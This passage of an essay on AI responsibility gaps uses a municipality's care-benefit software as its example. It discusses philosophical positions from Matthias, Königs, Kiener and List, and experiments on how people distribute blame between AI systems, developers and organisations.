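The argument therefore does not apply to several public scandals. People chose the averaging behind Robodebt and the rules in Spain's BOSCO program, and anyone with access could have read them. The argument applies better to Parent A's software, because it learned from old decisions. But if the software's weights stay fixed after training, it is still less of a problem than the elevator, because the municipality can test the same model it uses.

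Robert Sparrow made a similar argument against autonomous weapons in 2007. As Königs (2022) recounts in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Sparrow thinks that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and that killing people when nobody can be responsible treats them "like vermin".

### Four gaps in one municipality

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people use the term "responsibility gap" for four different problems. The examples in the table apply their categories to Parent A's municipality.

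| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The software misjudges a rare combination of illnesses that no reasonable test would have included |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to each other | The caseworker cannot tell a colleague why she agreed with the score |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its conduct to a forum | The elected council asks how the software defines "serious", and only a private supplier knows |
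| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to do so | Everyone assumes that someone else compares the software with current medicine |

Only the culpability gap concerns blameworthiness, since the two accountability gaps concern answerability and can exist even when somebody is clearly to blame. When there is a gap in active responsibility, Parent A can often blame the director who never gave anyone the job. Adensamer and colleagues call such an unassigned duty a "responsibility vacuum". They worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to develop a digital tool that helps employers and works councils find these vacuums when they introduce decision software.

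Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap existed before learning machines, since bureaucracies already had one in the problem of many hands. In their view, opaque software gives more people a genuine excuse, because they could not have foreseen the result.

### Blame for using what nobody could predict

An obvious reply to Matthias is that people chose to use the machine. Königs imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to find out what could go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted the accident, but she is clearly to blame because she should have tried to reduce the risk. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious.

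Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly argue that blame for such harms is indirect and falls on the designers, manufacturers or regulators who let the machine operate at an unacceptable level of risk. If none of these people did anything wrong, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp consider the harm blameless and see no responsibility gap, just as there is none when lightning strikes a careful person's house.

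Matthias anticipated part of this reply. In a footnote he accepts that a maker might be to blame for selling learning elevators without warning of the dangers. He treats this as a separate point, partly because there may be no safer alternative. The lack of an alternative is plausible for a vehicle on Mars, which has to steer itself because radio signals from Earth take 20 minutes to arrive, but much less so for a municipality, which could go on using caseworkers.

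He also dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97 per cent of elevators work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular one will. This makes blame too hard to deserve. Suppose a director knows that about 3 per cent of the software's refusals are wrong, so that out of 1,000 families refused, about 30 will wrongly get nothing. The director can't name them in advance, but a driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child might run into the road either. The director's blame depends on whether they had good enough reasons to run the risk and took reasonable precautions.

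A machine can sometimes leave nobody to blame. If caseworkers got 5 per cent of refusals wrong, the director chose the option that harms fewer people. The 30 families have still suffered a wrong, and perhaps nobody is to blame for it. So the reply makes the gap much smaller but doesn't close it.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller find it acceptable that sometimes nobody is to blame. They argue that bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and we still build them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, whereas people disagree about what it involves for AI. This is a good answer, because if "reasonable" means only what other municipalities do, nobody can be blamed for following a low standard that the others share.

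### One refusal and four careful people

Suppose the municipality's standard was high. The buyer compared three products and asked each supplier about rare illnesses. The developer removed old decisions based on outdated diagnoses. The tester tried the software on 2,000 closed cases, chosen at random. The head of office, who signs the letters, had enough time to read every file and often rejected the software's drafts.

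Parent A's child has a serious illness and a much milder one. In the training data, parents of children with only the mild illness nearly always received refusals, so the software has learned to lower the score whenever the mild illness appears, even alongside a serious one. It drafts a refusal that gives infrequent attacks as the reason. The hospital's letter is ambiguous about how often they occur, and the head of office finds the draft convincing. On appeal, a specialist explains how the two illnesses make each other worse, and Parent A wins.

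If one application in 5,000 involves both illnesses, the chance that a random sample of 2,000 contains none is (4,999/5,000)<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 67 per cent. The tester could have invented files that combine illnesses. But 400 illnesses form 79,800 pairs, and working out the right answer for each would take 26,600 hours at 20 minutes a pair. It is hard to call the tester careless for not doing this, at least until a faster method exists.

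This case meets a challenge from Königs, who asks anyone who believes in the gap to describe conduct that is blameless with an autonomous system but would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine. If a programmer had written the rule "refuse if the mild illness is present", the tester could have found the mistake by reading the rules, and not reading them would have been careless. Because the software learned the pattern instead, the random test was a reasonable precaution.

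In a version of the case without software, a lawyer writes guidance on the mild illness, a medical adviser applies it to the ambiguous letter, the caseworker drafts the refusal, and the head of office signs it. All of them are careful, and the specialist's explanation surprises them. Parent A again has a wrong refusal and nobody to blame, so this result does not require a machine.

The cases differ in who made the mistake. The adviser's belief that the illness was not serious was excusable, but the adviser can still explain it, regret it and do better next time. In the hybrid version, the head of office held the same mistaken belief, though the software suggested it. In a fully automated version, nobody would have considered whether this child was seriously ill, so Parent A could not point to anyone who had misjudged the case, even excusably.

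The excuse also no longer holds once Parent A has won, because the municipality then knows about the combination and can search its files for other children who have both illnesses. If it refuses the next such family in the same way, somebody is probably to blame.

### Who has to answer when nobody is to blame?

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that cases like this contain too much responsibility, not too little. He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. The parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

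Kiener generalises from the driver's case, arguing that people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. By this test, the buyer, the developer, the tester and the head of office all owe Parent A an answer. Most philosophers would disagree, because they hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgement.

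He admits that his view creates a practical problem. Questioning everyone who contributed isn't feasible, and picking one person would be arbitrary. For official decisions, the law has already dealt with much of this problem by making the municipality answer for the refusal, so Parent A doesn't have to track down a programmer who may live in another country.

Kiener also suggests that someone can volunteer to answer. Nyholm and Lang propose that people involved in using opaque medical AI voluntarily take some responsibility for harms even when they are not strictly to blame. A director who did this would give Parent A a person to talk to. Expecting the same of the official who signs the letters would be a bad idea, because that official could easily end up in a moral crumple zone.

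### Can the municipality itself be to blame?

Perhaps Parent A can blame the municipality even if no individual in it did wrong. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be a fitting target of blame. For that, it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes.

A group can reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from its own findings, which is one reason to take this question seriously. Suppose a panel of three officials must decide whether Parent A meets three necessary conditions.

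| | Is the illness serious? | Is care at home necessary? | Should the parent provide it? | Grant the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second official | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third official | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official reasons correctly from his or her beliefs, and all of them refuse the claim. Yet for each condition, a majority found that Parent A met it. The panel would have granted the claim if it had voted on the conditions instead of the result, so the fault lies in the group's voting method.

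A municipality can fail in the same way with software. The tester knows that the sample contained few children with two illnesses, and the health department knows that such children are becoming more common. Neither knows both facts, so neither has reason to worry. The municipality has both facts and could have arranged for them to be shared. It is then fair to blame the municipality, but Thompson's objection still applies, since blaming only the organisation can hide an individual who did know.

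In the case of the four careful people, blaming the municipality does not help if it was also well organised. An organisation needs knowledge and control to deserve blame, just as a person does.

List extended the comparison to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He tentatively argues that an AI system could one day be a responsible agent, as a company can. Until then, he would allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if somebody has accepted liability for them. A public authority mostly meets this condition already, to the extent that the law lets people bring claims against it.

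### Would it matter if nobody were to blame?

Königs rejects the common worry that people will be careless if nobody is to blame. He argues that careless people remain blameworthy and only careful ones escape blame. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for a harm even if they are not to blame for it. Matthias himself notes that society spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. A municipality in effect does this when it compensates Parent A without proof of fault.

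In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, a 2025 reply to Königs, Champagne objects that nobody can coherently accept that there is a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it, because a gap is by definition something that ought not to be there. Königs had foreseen this objection and wrote that if "gap" implies a problem, then his claim is that there are no gaps. So the objection affects how he should describe his view more than whether it is right.

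Others want to drop or replace the concept of a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include new technologies. We can certainly criticise and correct a program, but Parent A would probably not be satisfied with that. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept incoherent and prefer to discuss "control gaps", the differences between the control a system exercises and the control it morally ought to have. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), also by Veluwenkamp, covers both machines and organisations, and proposes one concept for problems of knowledge and another for problems of control.

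The idea of a control gap is useful to authorities because they can look for one before anyone gets hurt. The municipality's software should respond to how two illnesses interact but doesn't, and this is worth correcting whether or not anyone is to blame.

John Danaher goes furthest and welcomes some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, and that handing them to a machine can spare people the burden of choosing. Suppose the municipality has one place in a respite home and two families who need it equally. Letting a machine choose between them could spare an official years of guilt.

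This argument covers few official decisions, and a lottery would often work just as well. It doesn't cover Parent A's claim, because the statute gives Parent A a right to the money if the conditions are met. Politicians may also call a choice tragic when they have simply provided too little money. They could have paid for a second place, and they should answer for not doing so.

### Whom do people blame?

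The public may blame someone who did nothing wrong, or fail to blame someone who did. Public reactions still matter because they influence whom newspapers pursue and what laws parliaments pass.

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) warned that explanations could misdirect blame, although many people hope explanations will help trace a decision back to the humans behind it. We usually blame those who act for bad reasons, so software that comes with reasons for its decisions may look like something we can blame. An explanation can also make the person affected seem to have been in control. If the municipality writes that it would have approved the claim "if the hospital had recorded weekly attacks", a reader may conclude that Parent A should have got a better letter from the hospital. Developers could exploit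 both effects to avoid blame.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 participants. Each participant read a short story in which an AI system makes a decision about a person called Taylor, then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the organisation using it deserved.

In the first experiment, with 209 people, a system rejected Taylor's job application. In different versions, it gave no explanation, cited a lack of experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Citing a lack of experience did not change how much people blamed anyone. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the system.

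The second experiment, with 406 people, used a story set in a hospital, where the system classified Taylor as a non-critical patient although she had symptoms of a heart attack. Depending on the version, she received medication after eight hours or died waiting. Her death increased blame most for the hospital, while a sexist explanation mainly increased blame for the developer. A third experiment, with 538 people, produced similar results with other illnesses and with racial discrimination. The researchers also tried to make the system seem more autonomous in some stories, but participants hardly noticed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether autonomy matters.

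How much people blamed the system depended mostly on whether they thought a machine can be blamed at all. Those who rejected the idea gave the system almost no blame. Those who stressed the machine's part in the decision blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans, but they did not blame the developer any less.

In these results, explaining a decision did not move blame from people to the machine. This is evidence against the first half of the 2022 warning, at least for short written explanations. The results don't settle the other half, because participants did not rate how much blame Taylor deserved.

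The ratings also do not show that the developer and the hospital were in fact to blame. The experiments varied the explanation and the harm, not how carefully anyone had tested the system. People blamed the hospital more when the patient died, although it had made the same choices when she survived. The public might likewise be angrier with the four careful people if Parent A lost the family's flat than if the appeal succeeded within a week, even though the four would have been equally careful in both cases.
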